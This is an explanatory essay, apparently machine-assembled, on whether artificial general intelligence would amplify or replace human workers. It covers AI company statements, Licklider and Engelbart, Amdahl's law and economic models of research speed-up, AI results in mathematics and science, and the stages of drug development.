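# Artificial general intelligence as an amplifier of human capability: the case for it, and the case that it would replace people

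## What it means for AI to amplify people or replace them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most of the cognitive work people do, unlike a chess program or a tax calculator, which does only one kind. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and most of them say it should amplify people, extending what they can do while they set its goals, rather than replace them. Supporters of this view add that AGI could speed up work on disease, climate change and inequality beyond the pace people would manage alone. Critics answer that a system able to do most human work will displace people whatever its makers intend.

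OpenAI (2019) gave an early, brief version of the claim in July 2019, when it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. It said it wanted AGI "to work with people" on problems that cross disciplines and that nobody could yet solve, such as those in climate change, healthcare and education. It likened AGI to a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach.

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* covered the Charter on 10 April 2018. The definition mentions people only as workers for AGI to outperform, and doesn't mention amplifying their abilities.

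Strictly speaking, both statements can be true. The Charter defines AGI by what the system is able to do, while the 2019 announcement describes how OpenAI would like people to use it. The word "most" in the Charter's definition also leaves some work in which people may still do better. The difficulty is that people's reason for working alongside a machine may disappear. A translator today checks a machine's draft because it contains errors, and the client pays for the checking for the same reason. If the system becomes better than the translator at checking too, the partnership will continue only if a client, an employer, a legislature or the developer wants it and someone pays for it.

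### What counts as AGI

OpenAI has used more than one definition of AGI. A later page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, applies the term to AI systems "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention autonomy or paid work. The 2019 announcement required a system to master more fields, to the level of a world expert, than any one person could. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reports a common usage in which AGI is the point at which AI matches people at all tasks, and superintelligence is whatever goes far beyond that. Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the World Economic Forum, uses a more modest definition, a system that can do tasks demanding human-like cognition across a range of digital settings. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also wants working robots before he will use the term.

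These differences matter to the translator. Under Larsen's definition, AGI might translate about as well as she does and still need her to hand it each job. Under the Charter's, it works autonomously and is better than she is at her job, and better than most other people at theirs. The looser meaning, AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, is good enough for most purposes, as long as the reader remembers that it leaves open how much the system does unprompted.

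An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps without being prompted for each one, using software or equipment. A translation program translates a paragraph when someone pastes one in, whereas a translation agent would take a publisher's brief, fetch the manuscript, translate it, look up the terminology, email the author with queries and send the invoice. Larsen calls this change "closing the loop", meaning that a system acts, observes the result and adjusts. In early 2026 he thought existing systems could do this in places and unevenly, with abilities far above a person's in some areas and surprising gaps in others.

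### One tool, several answers

Automation means a machine takes over a task that a person did. Augmentation means a machine makes a person better at a task they still do, or able to do a new one. The same product can do both, as the translator's case shows, though people often use the two words as if it had to do one or the other.

A translation agency might employ ten people who each translate 2,500 words a day. If it buys software that writes the first drafts, and each translator can then revise 5,000 words a day, the software has automated the task of drafting and augmented the translators by doubling their output. The same software could shrink or expand the occupation, depending on how much clients order. If they still order 25,000 words a day, the agency needs only five translators, and the other five lose their jobs. If cheaper translation raises orders to 75,000 words a day, the agency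 needs fifteen.

The claim that AI amplifies people is often about those who use it in place of a professional. The owner of a small hotel, who could never afford a translator, now puts her website into six languages by herself. She gained this ability by doing without the profession, so a claim that AI augments people is incomplete unless it specifies which people. When developers promise that AI will help someone understand a legal decision or a medical bill, they usually have in mind a person in the hotel owner's position, and whether AI augments the lawyer is a separate question.

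OpenAI draws a similar line in its analysis of the jobs transition. It expects jobs built on processing, checking or passing on standardised information to be at risk, because demand may not grow enough to offset the gain in productivity. It expects a larger group of jobs, including those of lawyers, accountants and software developers, to survive in reorganised form. It adds that employers still have to redesign workflows, manage errors and find out whether automation is cheaper. OpenAI has an interest in people believing the reassuring half of this forecast, but the reasoning is ordinary economics and does not depend on who offers it.

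### Licklider and Engelbart

People hoped for machines that would extend the mind long before any of these companies existed. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that he had tracked his own working hours and spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work that prepares the way for insight. Altman and his colleagues describe nearly the same division of labour today.

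Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of the tasks that people then thought only the brain could do. He allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, based on an estimate that machines would do militarily significant thinking by 1980, but he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

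In "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later invented the computer mouse, set out to increase a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He wanted to improve the person together with their language, tools, methods and training. To show how tools shape thinking, he tied a pencil to a brick, which made writing slow and clumsy, and argued that people with nothing better would have organised their thinking differently. In his best-known example, an architect sits at a screen and explores a building's design with a computer's help, but she still makes the design decisions. His scheme does not require a machine that could do the architect's job. AGI developers have adopted much of his vocabulary, but the machine they want to build is closer to the one Licklider expected to end the partnership between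 people and computers.

### What the developers say they want

OpenAI's fullest recent statement is *Built for broad benefit*, a plan that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in June 2026. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," Altman and Pachocki (2026) write, and they call such a future unfulfilling and dangerous. They expect the human role to become more important as AI improves, because people will set direction, make trade-offs and decide "what is worth doing". One of the three main company goals they list is to build an automated AI researcher. They believe that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with" its staff, and that AI doing AI research will come to determine the pace of progress.

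The two halves of the plan are compatible if the researchers keep choosing the questions and hand over the rest. But that is a much smaller job than the one they have now, and it is unclear how many people it would employ. In the translation business, the client decides what is worth translating, so human direction could remain intact even if no translators were left.

Altman's other statements that year shift between several arguments. In January, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) told readers that people who embrace AI reach a new level of productivity, citing as evidence that a typical power user uses seven times as much computing as a typical user. That figure measures use, and the company gave none for what power users produced. In April, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, promised empowerment and universal prosperity, conceded that governments might need new economic models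 to spread the gains, and could imagine periods when OpenAI would trade some empowerment for society's resilience against AI's risks. By early May he was writing on X, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people, not build "entities to replace them". He also thought pessimism about jobs was likely to prove wrong in the long term because people would find new and more fulfilling work, though this argument concerns what happens to people after they have lost their old work.

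Altman's forecasts have also changed. In 2023 he thought AI tools were good at tasks but bad at whole jobs, at least for the time being, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are very good at doing* (Mollman, 2023). He later described customer service jobs as "totally, totally gone" in the near future, a phrase that The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* quoted alongside his calmer comments from spring 2026. In May 2026 he told the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he was "delighted to be wrong", having expected more entry-level office jobs to disappear by then, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). He was revising his view of how fast the first effects arrive. The absence of the expected losses is good news about the AI of 2023 to 2026, but rather weak evidence about a system that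 meets the Charter's definition.

By the autumn Altman was talking less about jobs and more about control. At an energy conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, he said there "should not be a handoff to AI" and insisted that it remain a tool that serves people. In the same conversation, according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026), he claimed that AI had gone within the year from mostly trailing the smartest scientists to being "mostly smarter than them". He was speaking as a vendor, with new agreements with Abu Dhabi just signed, and he offered no measure of "smarter". Still, if he is even roughly right, people are supposed to direct a tool that is already mostly smarter than they are.

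OpenAI took up that problem four weeks later in *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. According to the summary in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI also accepts that even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably pursues the goals people intend, may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. On that view, keeping people in charge requires a small enough gap in ability as well as good intentions and good engineering.

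Mark Zuckerberg of Meta treats the choice as a question of who controls the system. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, he promises everyone a superintelligence of their own that helps them pursue their goals. He contrasts this with unnamed rivals who, he says, want to direct superintelligence centrally "towards automating all valuable work" and leave humanity on a dole. His examples concern creativity, friendship and personal growth, so the person he would amplify is a user of Meta's products, and he says very little about how that user earns a living. Meta dismissed nearly 8,000 employees in spring 2026 after projecting at least $125 billion of AI capital spending for the year, according to Axios. The layoffs do not show that AI took over those employees' work. A former Microsoft executive told Axios that layoffs can offset the cost of AI and that AI has become a convenient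 explanation for any cut.

Suleyman ties his promise to a design he calls "humanist superintelligence", in which systems built for particular domains, with real restrictions on their autonomy, would "support and grow human roles, not take them away". He argues that narrower systems are also easier to contain. This is more specific than anything in Zuckerberg's letter, but a narrow system could still replace the people who work in its domain, as a translation system could replace translators. Suleyman himself expects that within a few years a medical superintelligence will perform at expert level across the full range of diagnosis. He also concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, a problem he says companies and governments would have to solve together.

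Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed the same question at Davos in January 2026, in a session called "The Day After AGI". Hassabis sounded more optimistic. For roughly the next five years, he expects the usual pattern, with some jobs disrupted and new, perhaps more meaningful ones created, and he would tell undergraduates to become extremely good with AI tools. But after AGI arrives, he said, "we would be in uncharted territory".

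Amodei described engineers at Anthropic who no longer write code but edit what the model writes, much as the translator edits machine drafts. He also said he could foresee Anthropic needing fewer people at the junior level and then at the intermediate level. He stood by his earlier warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. He acknowledged that labour markets adapt, as when farm workers became factory workers and then office workers, but he fears AI will improve too fast for that to happen again. His co-founder Chris Olah later said at the Vatican in May that there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale.

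### Three claims in one

OpenAI's announcement of 2019 contains three separate claims, and most later versions of the amplifier claim repeat them together:

- AGI would speed up solutions to hard problems such as climate change and the provision of good, affordable healthcare.
- People would go on directing it.
- The gains would reach most people.

The claims that AI will speed up progress, that people will direct it, and that its gains will be widely shared are separate, and any one of them could be true while the others fail. A company could run a fully automated laboratory that finds cures quickly, with a handful of owners choosing the targets and keeping the profits. A government could keep firm control of a system that speeds up very little, because clinical trials and power stations take as long as before. The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Evidence about speed comes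 from laboratories, hospitals and power grids. Whether people direct AI depends partly on technical control and partly on whether a person's judgement still improves the result. The spread of the gains depends on wages, ownership and taxes.

The claims are also in tension. Amodei expects the fastest progress from AI that does the research itself, including research to improve AI, and every step that waits for a person slows the process down. So the more of the researchers' work AI does, the stronger the case that it speeds up progress, and the less there is for people to direct. Most people also receive their share of what an economy produces as pay for work. If AI did most of that work, they would have to receive their share some other way, and Hassabis told the Davos audience that he did not know whether the right institutions for that exist.

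## Why general AI might speed up research, and what would slow it

The most detailed argument that AGI would speed up research is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can run laboratory equipment through a computer, order materials and direct people. He assumes that the computers used to train such a system could then run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based that speed on 2024 systems, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty.

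The copies could each take a separate problem or cooperate on one. Amodei calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to imagine 50 million of them. How much sooner they would cure a disease depends on more than their number and speed. Amodei thinks they would speed up research, since he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very able people would make much faster progress. But he doesn't expect them to solve everything within days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time.

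Economists have a concept for the ground in between. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, so the marginal return to pilots, meaning the gain from one more, is zero. Amodei wants people to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way: how much faster or better does a task go if intelligence increases and nothing else changes? He lists five things that can run short when intelligence is plentiful:

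- Speed of the physical world. Cells and animals live at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each depends on the result of the one before.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them, and cleverer physicists would face the same shortage.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so even a huge increase in computing power extends the forecast only a little.
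- Human constraints. Laws, habits and governments slow the use of things that work. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight, though not everyone would agree that the fears about them were misplaced.
- Physical law. A computer needs a certain minimum of energy to erase one bit, whoever designs it.

Amodei expects these limits to slow research most at first. Over time, he argues, greater intelligence will let researchers get around several of them. They might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator, or make clinical trials cheaper and less necessary. Only the limits set by physical law are permanent. Much of his optimism depends on this argument, but it is the least supported part of his case, because he describes possible workarounds without estimating how long each would take. A new experimental method has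 to be tested before anyone can rely on it.

He then applies the idea to biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. One example is CRISPR, a method for editing genes. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and he gives three reasons for believing that intelligence now limits them. First, a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Second, many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for people to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Third, the successful projects were often small ones that few people thought promising, so money was probably not the main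 factor.

The same history allows other explanations. A researcher who has made one big discovery attracts better students, equipment and funding, which help with the next. A discovery that seems overdue in retrospect may have had to wait for other tools. Amodei mentions promising work that stalled for years because other scientists did not support it, and a cleverer laboratory might not have won them over. None of this refutes his factor of ten, but he calls it a guess.

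He adds that many of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He therefore estimates that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could bring 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments must wait for others.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer science puts numbers on the waiting. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

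S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole.

Suppose a research project takes 12 years. Its scientists spend 4 of them thinking, which includes reading, planning and analysing, and 8 waiting on experiments, so p is one third. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, it takes 0.4 years and the project takes 8.4, a speed-up of 1.43. If the thinking took no time at all, the project would still take 8 years, a speed-up of 1.5. On this arithmetic, making the thinking 100 times faster instead of ten would barely shorten the project.

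However, the formula holds only if the project keeps the same steps, and capable AI could change them. If the 8 years of waiting consist of four two-year experiments, better planning that makes two of them unnecessary would cut the waiting to 4 years. A new method that does the work of each experiment in six months would instead cut it to 2 years.

| Change to the 12-year project | Thinking (years) | Waiting (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
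|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Thinking ten times faster | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 1.43 |
| Thinking takes no time | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Thinking ten times faster, two experiments fewer | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 2.73 |
| Thinking ten times faster, each experiment takes six months | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 | 5 |

The formula also leaves out parallel work, because it measures only how long one project takes. A hundred such projects started together would each still take 8.4 years, but they would deliver a hundred results in that time. Amodei relies on this "massive parallelism."

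Needing fewer experiments, shortening them or running more at once could speed up research far more than faster thinking, but these gains are less certain. Someone has to show that a six-month method predicts what a two-year experiment would have found, and that may take several two-year experiments. A hundred parallel projects need a hundred sets of laboratories, technicians and materials, which a datacenter doesn't supply.

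In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones builds a model to estimate Amodei's marginal returns. He treats research as a set of tasks that people or machines perform. How fast a laboratory with a fixed budget can advance then depends on how many of the tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and how much the slow tasks hold back the rest. He mostly models this bottleneck with a harmonic mean, an average in which the smallest values count most. Amdahl's law is also based on a harmonic mean.

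About a third of research spending goes on things other than people's pay. Jones calculates that if machines became infinitely good at everything this money buys, research would advance 2.25 times as fast. Removing the machines' share of the delay multiplies the pace by 1.5, as in the 12-year project, and moving the money saved to the tasks that people do multiplies it by 1.5 again. But laboratories also spend this money on microscopes, buildings and electricity, which AI does not replace. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, infinite skill at them raises the pace by a factor of 1.44.

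In this model, the share of research tasks that AI takes over matters more than how well it does them. If AI took over a quarter of the tasks, even infinitely good AI could at most quadruple the pace of research. If it took over 90 percent, the limit would be 225 times the current pace. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over about half of researchers' tasks, however capable it is. Jones therefore expects large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly every task is thinking, and perhaps only modest ones in particle physics or drug development.

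Jones's estimate of the bottleneck is open to question because it comes from an earlier study of human research teams, and machines may combine differently. That study, which he wrote with a co-author, covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and looked at how results varied with the people on a team. He also offers a simpler check: his computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet our understanding of economics has not improved in proportion. The same reasoning applies to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Hassabis described it as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", as quoted in Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Jones answers that a radical gain at one narrow step does not by itself speed up drug design very much.

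### Harder ideas and slow sectors

Even a large speed-up may not last, because research tends to become harder as a field advances. Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into the number of researchers and the productivity of each. The number of components on a chip has kept doubling regularly, as Moore's law describes, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips fell by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Bloom and his co-authors found the same pattern in industries, products and firms.

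At that rate, productivity halves about every ten years. If AI gave research effort a one-time tenfold increase, the decline would cancel the gain in roughly 34 years, or sooner if ideas get harder to find as more are discovered rather than as time passes. A lasting acceleration needs research effort that keeps growing.

Automated researchers might supply that, because a company can add copies by adding computers. In reply to Bloom, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that automation could raise research output by far more than the growing difficulty lowers it, though it also calls the effect of automation the big unknown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that, in research on AI itself, a fixed number of automated researchers cannot keep growth exponential, however capable they are. Their number must also rise, so they must keep finding ways to run more copies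 on the same computers. If each doubling of research effort yields less than a doubling in efficiency, progress slows.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the bottleneck argument to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). When machines make some goods very cheaply, whatever machines do badly remains expensive and takes up a growing share of spending. The price of lighting has collapsed, for example, but a haircut takes as long as it ever did. Growth then depends on the sectors that are hardest to improve. The one exception they allowed was that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

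In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) looked for this effect in American history. They estimated that about 87 percent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if the list of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while the machines on the list kept improving at their actual pace. Most of the gain came from giving machines new tasks rather than from improving machines at the old ones. The figure is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms automated and when, a measurement they themselves call heroic.

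Charles Jones points out that a desk computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but that nobody has become 100 million times more productive (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that computers took over the arithmetic, while people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

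Optimists can accept all of this and still disagree about the future, because AGI, by most definitions, could choose a hypothesis, which a desk computer never could. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues (2026), summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), have a model in which growth becomes explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many tasks AI will leave to people and for how long, which cannot be settled by a past in which machines were always narrow.

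Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A LessWrong commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he imagines a million AIs slightly smarter than the best people but gives no reason why progress should stop there. Amodei had already addressed this in a footnote, where he expects AI to build better AI but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because, beyond a certain point, science outside AI is limited by experiments and data rather than intelligence.

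### What AI has done in research so far

Mathematics shows most clearly what intelligence can do alone, because a proof needs no experiments on animals or patients. In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, and the best system solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and soon solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the set saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected faulty problems in June and the set had shrunk from 50 to 43, but those changes cannot explain a rise of that size.

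Producing new results is a harder test than a benchmark, which consists of questions with known answers. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Even when a proof has been checked, mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they care about and whether the result matters, and until they do, the number of manuscripts shows only how much the model produced.

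Walker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* collects cases from early 2026 in which people kept more of the work. Amateurs solved long-standing mathematical problems with AI tools, which astonished professionals. Physicists at several universities reported that GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, had found a pattern in the behaviour of gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, which others had studied for 40 years. The amateurs are a good example of amplification, but like the hotel owner with her translated website, they gained an ability that had belonged to a profession.

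AI companies also measure how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model, Claude, had written more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. In a later post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. These figures count code and tasks, which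 are inputs to discovery, and they come from companies with a reason to want them high.

In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and further money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as if for a leading conference. They gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

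The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken machines, although nearly all the colleagues Kirgis polled beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Their failures were in judgement. They began with hypotheses that resembled the original researchers' own first ideas, tested them on small artificial datasets, and dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours. Their built-in reviewer rejected every draft, and they added caveats where a person might have started again. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, but used up its budget in just over two days.

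Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and that they could not test Anthropic's strongest model. Still, the pattern fits other evidence. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared 912 AI-written economics papers with human ones and found only 7 that beat the median human paper on both idea and execution. Weak ideas accounted for about 71 percent of the gap between the AI and human papers. Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) often expected ideas to be harder to automate than execution. Two of them said that producing many ideas is easy and that the hard part is telling good ones from bad.

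If so, AI now speeds up carrying out research while people still choose what research is worth doing. Altman and Pachocki say they want something close to this, but it may be temporary. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with stronger models, and their method makes it easy to see whether the gap in judgement closes.

### More papers, fewer questions

Faster output is only useful if it adds to knowledge. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. Physics World reports that the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received five times as many citations, according to Zhao's *AI has supercharged scientists—but may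 have shrunk science* (2026). But science as a whole covered a narrower range of questions. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around the same popular topics, duplicate one another's work and engage less with one another.

The personal gains could partly reflect who adopts AI, since ambitious, well-funded scientists may take up new tools first. The narrowing is harder to explain this way. But most of those decades came before chatbots, and the "AI" in the study includes early machine learning, which works only where plenty of data already exists and so would naturally draw people towards well-documented questions. An AI that could design experiments and gather its own data might not have that effect, but the study can't show whether it would.

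In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also worked with Kirgis on the test of AI agents, observe that the number of papers has grown exponentially while major discoveries have not kept up. They call this the production-progress paradox. Universities reward publication, so a tool that makes papers easier to write may widen the gap. Researchers who lack the training to use AI well also introduce errors, and the *ASAP RFC response*, a policy submission, cites more than 600 affected papers. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the situation to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the tollbooth. Amdahl's law applies here too, with reviewers and readers as the slow step.

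One reader of *How AI could slow scientific progress*, an online forum's summary of the essay, called its framing misleading, and the criticism is partly fair. The essay opens with forecasts of a century of progress in a decade, which concern AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, but its evidence comes from tools that help people write papers and fit models. That evidence shows that AI has so far strained the scientific system, but it is weak evidence about AI that could check its own results and replicate other people's. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that if scientists continue to compete for publications, making each of them more productive does not guarantee that anyone learns more.

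### The virtual biologist

Amodei answers most of these doubts by saying they concern the wrong kind of AI. The most common misconception he meets is that AI would only analyse data that biologists have collected, so poor data would limit it. He means a "virtual biologist" that would "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do". It would invent methods, design experiments and run them through laboratory robots, or tell people which experiments to do, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. In Licklider's scheme, people set the goals and judged the results while the computer did the routine work, whereas Amodei's AI would choose the experiments and people would carry them out.

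Benjamin Jones's arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. If people keep every research task they now do, and AI becomes infinitely good at the machines' tasks, his ceiling is 2.25 times the present pace. Amodei wants ten times or more. In Jones's model, AI could achieve that by taking over at least half of what researchers do. AI could also make people more productive at the tasks they keep, a route that Jones does not explore but that suits the amplifier claim better. Doubling their productivity would double the ceiling to 4.5, if their pay stayed the same. But even with AI infinitely good at the machines' tasks, a tenfold speed-up would need researchers to be more than four times as productive at everything left to them, including the judgement that takes up their time now.

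Narayanan expects AI to amplify human capability. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, he advises them to develop skills, taste and judgement that complement AI. He also expects AI to change the economy as electricity did, through a long process of adoption, unless something like self-improving AI disrupts that pattern. He is more hopeful about people's role, and he also forecasts slower change.

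Even a slower forecast can imply large gains. Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, living standards would be about 50 times today's after 150 years. People could still do much of the research under a speed-up of that size, which is less than one and a half times. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years would not leave them that role unless researchers themselves improved far more than anyone has yet measured. In his version, AI has to take over the biologists' own work, among other things, for biology to speed up.

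## Disease: what AI speeds up and what still takes years

Amodei's forecast is most specific about medicine. He expects that if powerful AI brings 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, doctors will be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases. He thinks cancer cases and cancer deaths could both fall by 95 percent or more, fairly simple treatments could prevent Alzheimer's disease, and people could live to about 150. He admits he has no rigorous method for making these predictions.

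His cancer figure does not quite follow from his starting point, that death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for the last few decades. At that pace, they would fall by 64 percent in fifty years and 87 percent in a hundred, and a 95 percent cut would take almost 150 years. AI would therefore have to improve on the old trend as well as speed it up.

### The path a drug takes

Most of these gains would reach patients as a drug or a vaccine. To make a drug, researchers find a target, usually a protein that helps cause the disease, and design a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in cells and animals, then in three phases of trials in people. If a regulator approves it for sale, health services then have to get it to patients. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that research and development can take up to 15 years and cost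 up to $2.6 billion.

The trial figures below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The estimate for the first step comes from a review article, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

| Step | Usual time | Share that move on | What AI does there now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | 4 to 5 years | Companies seldom report it | Searches data for targets, proposes and ranks molecules |
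| Cell and animal tests | Months or more for each animal study | Companies seldom report it | Predicts some failures before anyone makes the molecule |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | Supplies better-behaved molecules |
| Phase 2: first signs that it works, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Helps to choose the disease and the patients |
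| Phase 3: proof at scale, 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% | Little so far |
| Approval | 6 to 10 months after the FDA accepts an application | Most | Helps companies to prepare evidence |

On these figures, 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. For cancer drugs, fewer than 5 in 100 succeed, and the trials take 10.8 years on average, according to an estimate cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

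The longest times the FDA gives for the three phases of clinical trials add up to less than seven years. Yet the median drug took 10 years to complete clinical development in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, up from 8.9 years in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). IQVIA attributes this to slow recruitment, longer trials and gaps between trials. Recruitment alone took a median of more than 16 months in 2025 (IQVIA, 2026). Some of the delay is organisational, and much of it is unrelated to how fast a body responds to a drug.

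### Finding something to work on

The early steps are largely a search through data, which suits AI. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Some 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed that one of these genes was next to short, repeating pieces of DNA and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, which scientists also first noticed as an odd repeating pattern. Anthropic says the same search would take an expert weeks or months, and that its own scientists only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory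 work.

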